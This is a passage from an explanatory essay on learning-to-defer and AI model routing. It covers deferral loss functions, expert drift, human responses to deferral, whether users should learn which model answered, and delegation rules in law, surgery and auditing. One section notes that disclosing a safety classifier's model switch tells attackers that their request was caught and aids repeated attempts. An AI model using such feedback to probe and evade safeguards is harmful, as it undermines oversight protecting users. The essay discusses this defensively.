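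Some reasonable-looking surrogates fail even under ideal conditions. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) consider a system that chooses an expert and also decides whether to get extra information for that expert. Suppose expert A carries a penalty of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while expert B carries 0.20 either way. The best choice is then A without the information. A natural surrogate multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information. In one version, this gives each expert a score of twice the square root of the product of its two penalties, which is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. A system trained on this surrogate picks B, with twice the penalty of the best choice, because A's score includes the 0.90 penalty for an option the system would never have used, and more data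 would not correct the mistake.

### Several experts, some of them models

With several experts, the system adds each expert's expected error to that expert's fee and chooses the option with the lowest total. Its own answer has no fee. Mao and colleagues handle this by adding one extra label per expert. The experts, they write, may be humans or stronger but more expensive models, and they give the example of a language model that defers its uncertain answers to a more advanced one. Routing between models is therefore the same problem, with models as the experts and the price of running each one as its fee.

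The router's designer still has to put prices and mistakes on one scale. Take the invented prices used earlier, 1 cent for a weak model that is right 80% of the time and 10 cents for a strong model that is right 90% of the time. If a wrong answer costs *V* cents, the expected costs are

weak model: 0.2*V* + 1; strong model: 0.1*V* + 10.

The strong model is the better choice only if a wrong answer costs more than 90 cents. In a cascade, the service has already paid for the weak model's answer when it decides whether to call the strong one, so the threshold rises to 100 cents. On a harder request, which the weak model gets right only half the time, a router that chooses before either model has answered should pick the strong one if a wrong answer costs more than 22.5 cents.

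The best choice therefore depends on *V*, which the provider sets in a commercial service, either explicitly or through another setting with the same effect. A nurse asking about a drug interaction might put the cost of a wrong answer far above a dollar. Under a flat monthly fee, the provider pays for the computing and the user bears most of the harm from mistakes, so the provider has a reason to choose a lower value. Two routers can both be optimal and still send the same question to different models if their designers chose different values of *V*.

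To account for routing for safety, the loss must also include the harm someone could do with a correct answer. When OpenAI rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, it chose a model with lower scores on its published programming tests. A rule that minimises only mistakes plus fees would make that switch only if GPT-5.2 were sufficiently cheaper.

The system can also use an expert's answer without adopting it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts may be worth their fee only once the system has learned to subtract the error. On four test streams, the paper's method had a lower total cost than seven methods that used purchased answers unchanged. Correcting answers in this way makes it harder to say who answered, because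 the final figure comes partly from the expert and partly from the system.

### Experts who change

The standard theory treats *q* as fixed for a given kind of case, but people tire and providers update models. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases the radiologists correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If *q* changes with time, the best rule keeps the same form but uses the expert's accuracy at the moment of the decision.

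Mou and colleagues estimate that accuracy in two ways. One version of their system learns a separate deferral rule for each position in a work session. The other uses a network with a memory, which is also given whether the expert was right on the latest deferred case with a known result. They compared both versions with a standard system that has no information about time, on three tasks with simulated experts.

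On a task of sorting small images into ten categories, the simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. The system with a memory raised overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the largest gain and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the one with the smallest. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though with only 200 answers each, the smallest gain could have been due to chance. On chest X-rays, the average score rose from 0.792 to 0.836 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so this result does not predict the gain in a hospital.

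Most of the improvement on the image task came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback became more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system receives it only for the cases it defers. If the system stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot detect when the expert has recovered.

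Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use records of an expert's mistakes to monitor workers. A system that classifies its expert as tired decides more cases without them, which reduces human oversight just when the system may be wrong. They recommend that experts remain able to override the system.

Experts may also be unavailable, as when a clinician's shift ends or a model is overloaded. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) study a system that learns while in use, as its pool of experts changes. After each case, the only feedback it receives is whether the option it chose was right. They measure regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed rule of the same type, chosen with hindsight.

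Dang and colleagues prove that after *T* cases the expected regret grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), so the average regret per case shrinks towards zero, and the bound on that average halves each time the number of cases grows eightfold. If one option is clearly best in nearly every case, the bound on expected regret improves to √*T*, and the bound on the average halves with each fourfold increase in cases. The proofs assume that a simple linear formula is adequate for scoring the system's options, and that the sequence of cases and available experts does not react to the system's choices. They do not claim that their test data meet the condition for the faster rate.

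In their hardest published test, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four categories with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert started out knowing two of the categories and gradually shifted to the other two, and the experts' availability also varied. The system mostly consulted experts who were right on the stories it sent them, and its accuracy rose during the test.

To keep learning, such a system must sometimes choose at random. Under the schedule in the main proof, it still does so in one case in ten after a thousand cases, and in the news test the rate was about 3% at the end. The random choice may be an expert or one of the labels. This improves the system in the long run, but some people get an answer from a source chosen without regard to whether it was the best one for them.

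### Deferral on medical images

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, describes CoDoC, a system from Google's researchers that decides when a clinician should take over from an existing diagnostic AI in reading a medical scan. CoDoC needs only the AI's confidence score, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product whose workings are secret. It learns from past scans with a known outcome, for example from a biopsy, by comparing how accurate the AI and the clinicians were at each level of the AI's confidence. It then defers new scans to a clinician when their scores fall in the range where clinicians did better.

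DailyAI's *Google develops system to enhance the accuracy of AI medical diagnostics* reports that CoDoC reduced the work of reading scans by 66% and false positives by 25%, but Google DeepMind (2023) describes the medical setting as hypothetical.

Studies of this kind use answers that clinicians have already given and assume that they would give the same answers if an AI had just passed them the scans. If knowing that the AI deferred makes clinicians more careful, or less willing to make a diagnosis, the real results will differ.

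### What people do when told that the AI has deferred

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption on the task of saying whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Their AI deferred when its score fell between two thresholds, which they set so that it handed about 1% of pictures to people. They estimated that this would cut people's checking from 302 hours a month to at most about 3.

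The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 pictures, all of which the AI had deferred. Each person saw 20 pictures with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both. They chose the pictures so that the AI's prediction was right on exactly half.

People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a hard picture and concentrate, but they did not measure how long people looked. Seeing the AI's prediction reduced accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When the prediction was wrong and came without a message about deferral, people were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance.

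The AI's wrong predictions hurt people's answers more than its right ones helped, because people and the AI tended to find the same pictures easy. When the AI was right, most people would have given the same answer without it, so its prediction changed few answers. The researchers doubt that their exact results would hold for other data or more expert participants, though two wildlife specialists who took the same test also did better when told that the AI had deferred.

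A newer experiment with clinicians found a drawback. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure and asked them to choose treatments. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment.

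Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions. For the other 134, they hid the incorrect predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The table gives results for the conditions where the researchers hid the AI's prediction, or would have hidden it.

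| Measure | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians withheld | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring removed the unneeded treatments that wrong predictions had caused, but clinicians still withheld too many needed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians took a missing prediction to mean the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had confirmed in advance that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still shown may have drawn attention to the other conditions. Withheld treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the two groups also differed in age and training.

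The overall drop from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in withheld treatments was statistically significant. The patients without AI always came first, so the order may also have affected the results.

The two experiments made different comparisons, so their results are compatible. Bondi and colleagues compared people who knew of a deferral with people who did not, and found that knowing helped. Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians who knew of a deferral with clinicians working without AI. They had no group that received deferred cases without being told, so their result doesn't support keeping deferrals secret from experts. It suggests that the wording matters, and that a message beside a partial list of predictions may need to say that the missing conditions are still possible.

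Both results affect the deferral rule, because *q* should be the expert's accuracy after receiving the message. Suppose a designer instead used the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 62%. With no fee, the system would defer a case the model was 58% likely to get right. If the clinician who received the case was right only 55% of the time, deferring would lower the chance of a correct decision.

### What the loss leaves out

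The learning-to-defer loss depends on the case, the right answer, the answers available and the fee. If two services send the same cases to the same experts and get the same answers, they have the same loss, even if one names the source of every answer and the other conceals it. The loss is also the same whether or not a patient agreed to let a machine read the scan. A mistake adds 1 to the loss whether the model or the expert made it, so the total doesn't show who should be accountable for the mistake.

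What the expert is told can change *q*, and therefore the loss. A designer who cared only about the loss would tell experts about a deferral only when doing so made them more accurate. The calculation leaves out the person who relies on the answer, because it ends when the system produces the answer, before anyone has acted on it.

Designers can add other aims to the loss. Madras and colleagues, for instance, added a penalty for making more mistakes about one group of people than another. A designer could similarly penalize each undisclosed handover, but would first have to decide how many wrong answers to accept in exchange for one disclosure. The system would still conceal a handover whenever doing so reduced the rest of the loss by more than the penalty.

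A simple requirement to disclose every handover avoids that bargain. The provider can choose models by the optimal rule and then label each answer with its source. Unless labelling takes extra resources or changes how the experts work, the loss stays the same, so the argument for routing by this rule does not justify routing silently.

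## Do users need to know which model answered?

Efficient routing may not require silence, but that doesn't mean a provider owes users a label. One argument that it does has three premises:

1. A user should be able to learn a fact about an answer if the fact would reasonably change how they rely on the answer, pay for it or contest it.
2. The serving model is such a fact when the available models differ on the task.
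3. In routed systems, the available models often do differ on the task.

If all three are true, users of routed systems should often be able to learn which model answered. Services whose models are interchangeable may be an exception. A label behind a menu is enough for users who have a reason to look. But users who picked a model by name won't look, because they think they already know which one is answering. The provider has to tell them if it switches to a different model.

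Schmalbach (2026), in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, applies a similar test to every step between a request and its answer, including web searches and the choice of processing region. On this view, a fact about the route matters if it changes whether people can trust, reproduce, govern or challenge the answer.

### Why a good answer may not be enough

Users have a reason to want to know which model answered, even if they care only about the quality of the answer. They seldom know whether an answer is correct when they decide whether to rely on it, and the model's identity is evidence about that.

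The two invented models from earlier, a strong one that is right 90% of the time and a weak one that is right 80% of the time, show what the evidence is worth. Suppose a mistake costs the user $100, and checking an answer takes $15 of their time and always catches the mistake. An unchecked answer from the strong model costs $10 on average, so checking it isn't worthwhile. One from the weak model costs $20, so checking it is. If the router sends a random 70% of requests to the weak model and doesn't say which, an unchecked answer costs $17 on average, and the user should check everything at $15 each. With labels, the user checks only the weak model's answers, and the average cost falls to

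0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 10 = $13.50.

The label saves this user $1.50 per answer. A user who loses less than $75 from a mistake should never check, and one who loses more than $150 should always check, so the label would save neither of them anything. The objection is therefore right about reliance for many people.

But a customer who paid for the strong model and got the weak one has grounds for complaint even if the answer was perfect. Schmalbach adds that a correct answer can still be unacceptable to an organisation, for instance because the service processed it outside an agreed region or used a company the organisation had not approved.

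A second objection is that people who see too many notices stop reading them. Schmalbach accepts that most casual users will never inspect routing data, and warns that prominent labels could make a product feel "anxious, bureaucratic, or broken". *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that included a permanent banner saying that the chatbot was AI and not human. The banner had no detectable effect on any of the study's measures, perhaps because participants already knew this.

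This is a good argument against interrupting users with routine information, but the first premise doesn't require interrupting them. A provider can show the model's name in small print and notify users only of unexpected switches. These notices don't have to be constant, since even Anthropic's broad classifiers for Fable 5 triggered in few sessions.

### A name or a plain description?

Most people can't judge a model's quality from its name. A user who has never heard of Opus 4.8 learns little from seeing that name under an answer, and might learn more from "less capable model used". Someone who raises this objection to the second premise can agree that it matters which model answered and still doubt that naming it is the way to inform people.

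Plain information about quality helps people choose between AI systems. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, asked 330 people to make 30 decisions about possible skin cancers, loan applications and fake hotel reviews. For each one, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to any of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Participants who saw each system's accuracy delegated about as often as those who saw no such information, but picked poor systems less often. They also earned significantly more, except where poor systems were most common.

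Better information didn't prevent every mistake. Another group could identify systems that were right 90% of the time but delegated only 57.7% of decisions. All these participants saw the information before choosing a system, but users of a routed service see the label only when the answer arrives. At that point they can only accept the answer, check it or ask again.

A plain description such as "less capable" may be true of one task and false of another, as with DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro. A provider that wants to use the cheaper model also has a reason to describe it too favorably. If users know the model's name, they can look up independent tests and compare complaints. The most useful label would therefore give both the name and a description, for example "Answered by Opus 4.8, which is less capable on this kind of task", provided the company has evidence for the description.

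Without an accurate label, users may not be able to judge a model reliably just by working with it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models to use for three creative tasks. A web page first described the model either accurately or as a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before starting the tasks, people who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, while those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed as people used the model but did not close.

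The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description of the model had no significant effect on it. How well people did on the tasks also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. The model that answered therefore made a difference that users were poor at detecting, which supports the second premise. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human judges, though about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

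The same result suggests that labels probably wouldn't help much in this kind of work, because people who had an accurate description did not produce anything better. Morabito and colleagues point out that taking advice is different. In their tasks, the model wrote the material regardless of what the user believed about the model. Someone who asks for advice, such as a nurse asking about a drug interaction, has to decide whether to follow it, so misplaced trust leads directly to a wrong decision.

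### If the router chooses well

A good router sends a request to the weaker model only when both models would do equally well. The third premise is false for such a router, no matter how much the models differ overall. A label could even mislead users.

Suppose 70% of requests are easy, and both models get 98% of them right. On the hard 30%, the strong model is right 71% of the time and the weak one 38%, so their overall accuracy is about 90% and 80%. A perfect router sends every easy request to the weak model and every hard one to the strong model. The weak model's answers are then right 98% of the time, compared with 71% for the strong model's. A user who double-checks whenever the label says "less capable model used" is therefore checking the answers that are more likely to be right. This user needs to know how often the service gets this kind of request right.

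Published tests give little reason to assume that routers choose this well. The best router that Li and colleagues tested missed most of the hardest questions. A fallback doesn't depend on predicted quality, so the third premise is well supported whenever the substitute is weaker at the task.

Switching models mid-conversation can also change results in ways that single-question tests miss. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a 2026 paper, examined conversations that one model began and another continued. On questions about a passage of text, switching from GPT-5-nano to DeepSeek-v3.2 lowered the score by about 0.04, while switching from Gemini 3 to GPT-5-nano raised it by about the same amount. The second model sometimes stayed consistent with earlier answers instead of going back to the passage. The effect depended on which model came first, so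 a provider can't infer it from the two models' separate scores.

Users may not notice when the model changes mid-conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a substitute model picks up some of the previous model's style when it can see that model's earlier replies, and that the effect is strongest at the beginning of the substitute's own reply. The first lines of a reply are therefore the least informative part for judging whether the model has changed.

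### The case for secrecy

The three premises give providers a reason to disclose, but a stronger reason could override it, and safety is the best candidate. If a service announces that a safety classifier has switched models, it also tells anyone seeking dangerous help that the classifier caught their request. Attackers can try repeatedly and may need to succeed only once, so this feedback is more useful to them than to an innocent user who sees one notice a month. Anthropic defended its hidden restriction on Fable 5 partly by citing this risk.

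Secrecy can also benefit innocent users if it lets the provider aim the safeguard more narrowly. For example, a visible safeguard might catch 5% of their requests and delay them ten minutes each time, while a hidden one catches only 0.1%. With the visible safeguard, users lose an average of half a minute per request. If an unexplained bad answer wastes an hour, the average loss with the hidden safeguard is 0.06 minutes, and users choosing in advance should prefer it. If a bad answer wastes two eight-hour days, the average loss is 0.96 minutes, and they should prefer the visible safeguard. The two losses are equal when a bad answer wastes a little over eight hours. Secrecy is therefore easier to defend for short, self-contained answers than for work that people build on for days, such as the engineering that Anthropic's restriction covered.

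One reply is to disclose only a broad category. Schmalbach suggests that users see a phrase such as "safety restriction applied", while the provider keeps its thresholds and filters private. The record would show that the provider had withheld details and why. This only partly answers the objection, because an attacker still learns that the safeguard triggered. If the provider named the model but gave no reason for the switch, it would reveal less, because services also switch models when they are busy or a user reaches a limit. But users flagged by mistake wouldn't know to report the error.

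Another reply is to tell auditors more than users. In a controlled setting, auditors could examine the complete records, count the false positives and check that the provider was not using safety as a pretext to save money. This would protect users as a group, but an engineer who has just received a bad answer would still not know to distrust it. Schmalbach's proposal includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how much any of these notices would help attackers.

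A provider that thinks it too dangerous even to tell users that the model was switched can refuse the request instead. Refusal also gives attackers feedback, but it doesn't mislead anyone. Hiding the switch has an advantage over refusing only if the provider wants flagged users to believe the stronger model answered, which deceives innocent users as well as attackers. Providers therefore have a much weaker case for hiding the name of the model that answered than for keeping the classifier's criteria secret, where the case is strong.

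### What users say they want

The largest body of evidence on what users want comes from the protests over GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts published on X with the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. About 27,560 contained a specific demand, and many contained more than one.

| Demand | Share of posts that made any demand |
|---|---|
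| Accountability, including disclosure and explanation of major model changes | 46% |
| Keeping or restoring GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to interventions in the model's behaviour, including routing | 21% |
| More control over the choice of model | 20% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

These protesters evidently wanted more than their old model back. But the accountability category also covers demands that OpenAI respond to users and accept responsibility, so the 46% doesn't measure how many people want a label on each answer. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, which averaged almost ten posts each. Wu sorted the posts with a language model, GPT-4o mini, and has not finished testing how reliably it recognised the demands.

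In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest in August 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work or similar purposes. Of the posts that complained of losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of other posts, but the two groups showed no clear difference in the language of grief. Being overruled seems to have been a separate grievance, which a notice that the model has changed would not remove.

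Both studies count what protesters chose to write instead of surveying users, so they leave out people who didn't mind the changes or never noticed them. Their figures therefore don't measure what share of ChatGPT's users want to know which model answered.

### What users do with a label

Experiments show that people act on simple labels when choosing. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes one in which 365 people in the United Kingdom chose between two fictional models, both secretly GPT-4o mini. When participants saw only star ratings, 4.7% chose the three-star model over the five-star one. When they also saw an energy grade that favoured the three-star model, 39.3% chose it.

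Among participants who saw energy grades, those who picked the three-star model reported lower satisfaction and quality than those who picked the five-star one, although the two models were identical. Participants chose their own model, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Still, the result fits Morabito and colleagues' finding that a description can influence people's opinion of a model. Providers have some reason to fear that an unflattering label will make customers unhappy with equally good answers.

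Morabito and colleagues also recorded how people worked. In the last task, people invented funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Those who expected a stronger model sent more messages and submitted text closer to the model's wording, while those who expected a weaker one wrote longer messages and contributed more themselves. An overstated label can thus encourage people to rely more on a model, though it didn't measurably change the quality of the results in this experiment.

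Warnings about a chatbot can fail to change people's decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the measure. It did not reliably make them less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship. The study measured intentions, not later behaviour, and the warning described how the chatbot might behave, not which model it was. Even so, a provider that routes users to a model likely to give bad advice shouldn't rely on a label to protect those users.

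### Hard cases

If a cheaper model does equally well, users don't need to know its name to decide how far to trust the answer. The name can still matter to a customer who paid for the more expensive model. A subscriber on a flat fee has no grounds to say they were overcharged for a single answer, but may want to know the general routing policy before renewing. The provider also needs evidence that the models do equally well on that kind of task, and because it keeps the savings, users have reason to want someone else to check.

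A person in crisis is in no state to compare models, and knowing the model's name is unlikely to improve any decision they make at that moment. The name might matter later to that person, a therapist or a family trying to understand what the service said. A policy announced in advance, as OpenAI's was in outline, and a label that stays in the conversation's history would together satisfy the first premise without interrupting the conversation. The person's distress justifies delaying disclosure, so the same delay isn't justified in every conversation that touches on feelings.

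A silent upgrade can harm people even when the new model is better on average. Schmalbach invents a company, Northstar, whose product summarises contracts for lawyers. Northstar tested the product on a March version of a model but accessed the model through an alias, which by the time of the failure pointed to an April version that condensed exceptions more aggressively. One summary then left out an exception to an indemnity (a promise to cover another party's losses). A general warning that the alias could change would have alerted Northstar to the risk, but Northstar needed to know which version produced each summary to work out which ones to recheck. Someone who uses the same alias to draft a birthday message has no comparable need.

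Users of a companion chatbot rely on its manner, so equal test scores don't make two models interchangeable to them. Lai quotes a user who wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Many users complained that GPT-4o's successors were colder. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, no earlier published study had measured whether this was true. The complaints are good evidence of what users experienced, whatever the measured differences between the models. One clear notice when the model changes can spare users from wondering whether they caused the change, and would do so better than a reminder under every affectionate message.

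Given the earlier arithmetic, doctors and lawyers may not need the label more than other users do. A lawyer who could lose a case over one false citation should check every citation, whichever model supplied it. The label matters more for mistakes that take a long time to find, such as an omission from a long summary, because the lawyer can't reread every contract in full and has to decide where to look. It also shows whether the answer came from a model the firm had tested or approved. Clients and patients never see the service, so they depend on the professional to notice a problem.

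### Who needs which disclosure

People deciding whether to use or pay for a service need policy disclosure, and so do people who might one day turn to it in distress. It is usually enough for people who ask everyday questions and let the router choose the model. But users have to see the disclosure, and they may miss it in release notes. That is where OpenAI announced the end of automatic switching for free users, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* credits WIRED with spotting the entry.

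Users who request one model and get another need to be told which model wrote each answer. So do professionals, developers and researchers whose tests or approvals cover only particular models, customers who pay different prices for different models, and users who want to dispute being switched to another model for safety reasons. People who use AI companions need to be told when the model changes. Disclosure can be delayed if the user is in crisis.

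Some users don't need to know which model answered, because they let the service choose, pay the same whichever model it picks, and would treat the answer the same way. This is usually true of someone who asks for a joke or a dinner recipe, but the provider can't be sure, because the recipe may be for a guest with a severe allergy. The practical approach is to label every answer unobtrusively and interrupt the user only when the answer came from a model other than the one they chose.

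## What professions require when work is delegated

Lawyers, surgeons and auditors delegate parts of their work every day, and few clients would want to be told each time. Their professional rules therefore give the client, or the public, a right to know about only some of this delegation. The three sets of American rules below differ on what must be disclosed.

### Law

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt, often with changes. Five of the rules bear on delegation:

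- Rule 1.4 requires lawyers to consult clients about how they will pursue the clients' aims, and to answer reasonable requests for information.
- Rule 1.5 requires reasonable fees. If lawyers from different firms divide a fee, the client must agree to each lawyer's share.
- Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without informed consent, unless doing so is an implied part of the work or an exception applies.
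- Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that other lawyers, and helpers who are not lawyers, meet professional standards.

The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) applies these rules to outsourcing, which ranges from photocopying to hiring foreign lawyers to draft patent applications. A lawyer may outsource all of this but remains responsible to the client for competent work.

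Whether a law firm must tell a client that it has delegated work depends largely on how closely the firm supervises that work. In 1988 the ABA's ethics committee decided that a firm ordinarily need not tell a client about a temporary lawyer, because anyone who hires a firm accepts that its staff will see the file. In 2008 the committee explained that this view assumed the firm supervises temporary lawyers closely and can discipline or dismiss them like employees. If a temporary lawyer works independently, the firm must tell the client, who can refuse. Most outsourcing lacks this control because another company usually employs the workers. Without that control, the law firm needs the client's informed consent before giving them any confidential information.

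The limits on fees depend on how the firm bills. Suppose it pays a contract lawyer $60 an hour. It can charge the client $150 for that hour as legal services, without revealing what it paid, as long as $150 is a reasonable fee. If it lists the hour as an expense instead, it can charge only the $60 plus a fair share of its overhead, unless the client has agreed to more.

In 2012 the ABA added a comment to Rule 1.1, on competence, advising that lawyers should ordinarily get a client's informed consent before hiring lawyers from outside the firm. The ABA Journal article *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing* reported that the revisions changed the commentary but not the text of the rules. The ABA also changed the title of Rule 5.3 from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which fits software better.

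The ABA addressed generative AI directly in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Lawyers don't have to tell clients every time they use an AI tool, but they must if the client asks or the terms of engagement require it. They must also consult the client if the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case. Before entering a client's information into a tool that learns from its users' inputs, they need the client's informed consent, because the tool might later reveal the information to others. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough to obtain that consent. In less clear cases, one consideration is whether knowing about the tool would affect the client's confidence in the lawyer's work.

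How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task. Under Formal Opinion 512, for example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a sample and found its summaries accurate.

ABA opinions are persuasive but do not bind state bars or courts, as the law firm Katten notes in *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*. Florida's bar goes further on confidentiality and recommends informed consent before a lawyer discloses confidential information to any outside company's AI program, whether or not the program learns from it. States also revise their guidance, as the Virginia State Bar did in *Revisions to LEO 1850 regarding the outsourcing of legal services* (2021), so a firm has to check the current version in each state where it practises.

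### Surgery

Surgical patients often choose a particular surgeon but are unconscious during the operation, so the rules on substitution are strict. *Substitution of Surgeon*, an opinion in the American Medical Association's code of ethics, allows patients to accept or refuse a substitute. The surgeon must tell the patient that other professionals will take part and whether the surgeon will personally supervise them, and must obtain informed consent. The opinion doesn't expressly require the surgeon to name the other professionals.

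A resident, who is a doctor in specialist training, can therefore perform part or all of an operation. In a 2008 report, included as background in the American Medical Association's *Substitution of Surgeon* (2022), the association's ethics council advised surgeons who delegate parts of a procedure to actively supervise it. If the resident operates without that involvement, the council said, the patient should be fully informed. The council also considered it unethical for surgeons to schedule two operations at the same time and not fully participate in either, unless the patients have given informed consent.

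The association was blunter in 1982, calling undisclosed substitution "a deceit". It added that when a surgeon merely assists a resident, the resident is the operating surgeon, and if the patient doesn't know this, the operation is "ghost surgery". On this definition, the surgeon is the person who actually operates, even if the hospital's form names someone else.

### Perna v. Pirozzi

The leading case on ghost surgery is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983). In May 1977 Thomas Perna went into hospital and learned that he needed an operation to remove kidney stones. By his account, he asked for Dr Pirozzi, a urologist who had treated him before. The consent form he signed authorised Pirozzi and unnamed assistants to operate. The next day two other members of Pirozzi's group practice, Dr Del Gaizo and Dr Ciccone, performed the operation while Pirozzi was off duty.

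The doctors testified that their group shared its patients and decided just before each operation who would perform it, unless a patient had asked for a specific surgeon. Nothing indicated that Perna knew of this custom, and the two surgeons did not know that the form named only Pirozzi. When Perna returned to hospital with complications in June, he learned who had operated on him.

The Pernas sued for malpractice and argued that the doctors had failed to obtain informed consent. They resisted treating their claim as battery, the legal term for touching people without their consent. But the court thought informed consent was the wrong description of what had happened. In an informed consent case, the patient agreed to the procedure but complains that the doctor withheld facts about its risks or the alternatives. That is a form of negligence, so the patient has to show that the doctor's disclosure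 fell below the required standard.

Perna had agreed to surgery by Pirozzi. He did not dispute what the doctors had told him about the risks, or say that he would have refused the operation had he known more. But if his account was right, he had not consented to surgery by Del Gaizo and Ciccone at all, and better information about kidney surgery would not have changed that. The court concluded that surgery in those circumstances is a battery, even if the surgeon operates skilfully and the patient benefits.

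The classification affects what a patient has to prove and can recover. In a battery claim, the patient does not have to show that the care was poor. A patient whom the surgery did not harm is still entitled to nominal damages, and a jury can award more for the distress of finding out later. The patient can also recover for any injury the operation caused, even without negligence, and a court can add punitive damages where appropriate.

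Pirozzi had not touched Perna during the operation, so the court applied a different theory to him. He had allegedly broken his agreement to operate and his duty to a patient who trusted him. The court classed this as malpractice and compared it to operating on the wrong part of the body. Perna had to show that the breach had harmed him to win this claim. The court did not decide what Perna and Pirozzi had agreed. It ordered a new trial because the first judge had wrongly excluded evidence.

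A group practice can avoid the problem by explaining in advance that any of its members may operate. A patient who accepts this has consented to all of them. The court also made an exception for emergencies and for patients who cannot consent.

Later New Jersey cases clarified how far *Perna* reaches. In 1991 the New Jersey Superior Court read it as requiring no intent to injure, so a substitute surgeon's good intentions are no defence. In *Howard* (2002), a surgeon had allegedly misrepresented his experience and credentials. The state's Supreme Court cited *Surgery by an Unauthorized Surgeon as a Battery* (Lundmark, 1996), which defines ghost surgery as surgery by someone to whom the patient has not consented. *Perna* did not help the patient, because the surgeon he had agreed to did operate, but the patient could still claim a lack of informed consent. In *Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr.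 Steven M. Reich* (2005), the patient got the right surgeon but not the assistant he expected, and had no proof that this had injured him. The trial judge rejected his claims of battery, breach of contract and breach of duty. Both cases suggest that a substitution counts as ghost surgery only if it replaces the person whose work the patient chiefly agreed to.

### Auditing

Shareholders rely on audits but have little say in who carries them out, and the lead auditor of a large company often uses firms in other countries to check the company's subsidiaries. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, requires the lead auditor to disclose their involvement publicly. For each audit report it issues, the lead auditor files the PCAOB's *Form AP*, which names the partner in charge and every other accounting firm that contributed at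 least 5% of total audit hours. The form also gives each firm's location and its share of the hours, either exactly or within a range. For firms below 5%, the lead auditor reports only how many there were and their combined share.

In an audit of 10,000 hours, a firm that worked 500 hours would appear by name, but three firms that worked 400 hours each would appear only as three firms with a combined 12% of the hours. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025) explains that firms in the lead auditor's own global network count as other firms, so the duty to name them applies even when they share its brand.

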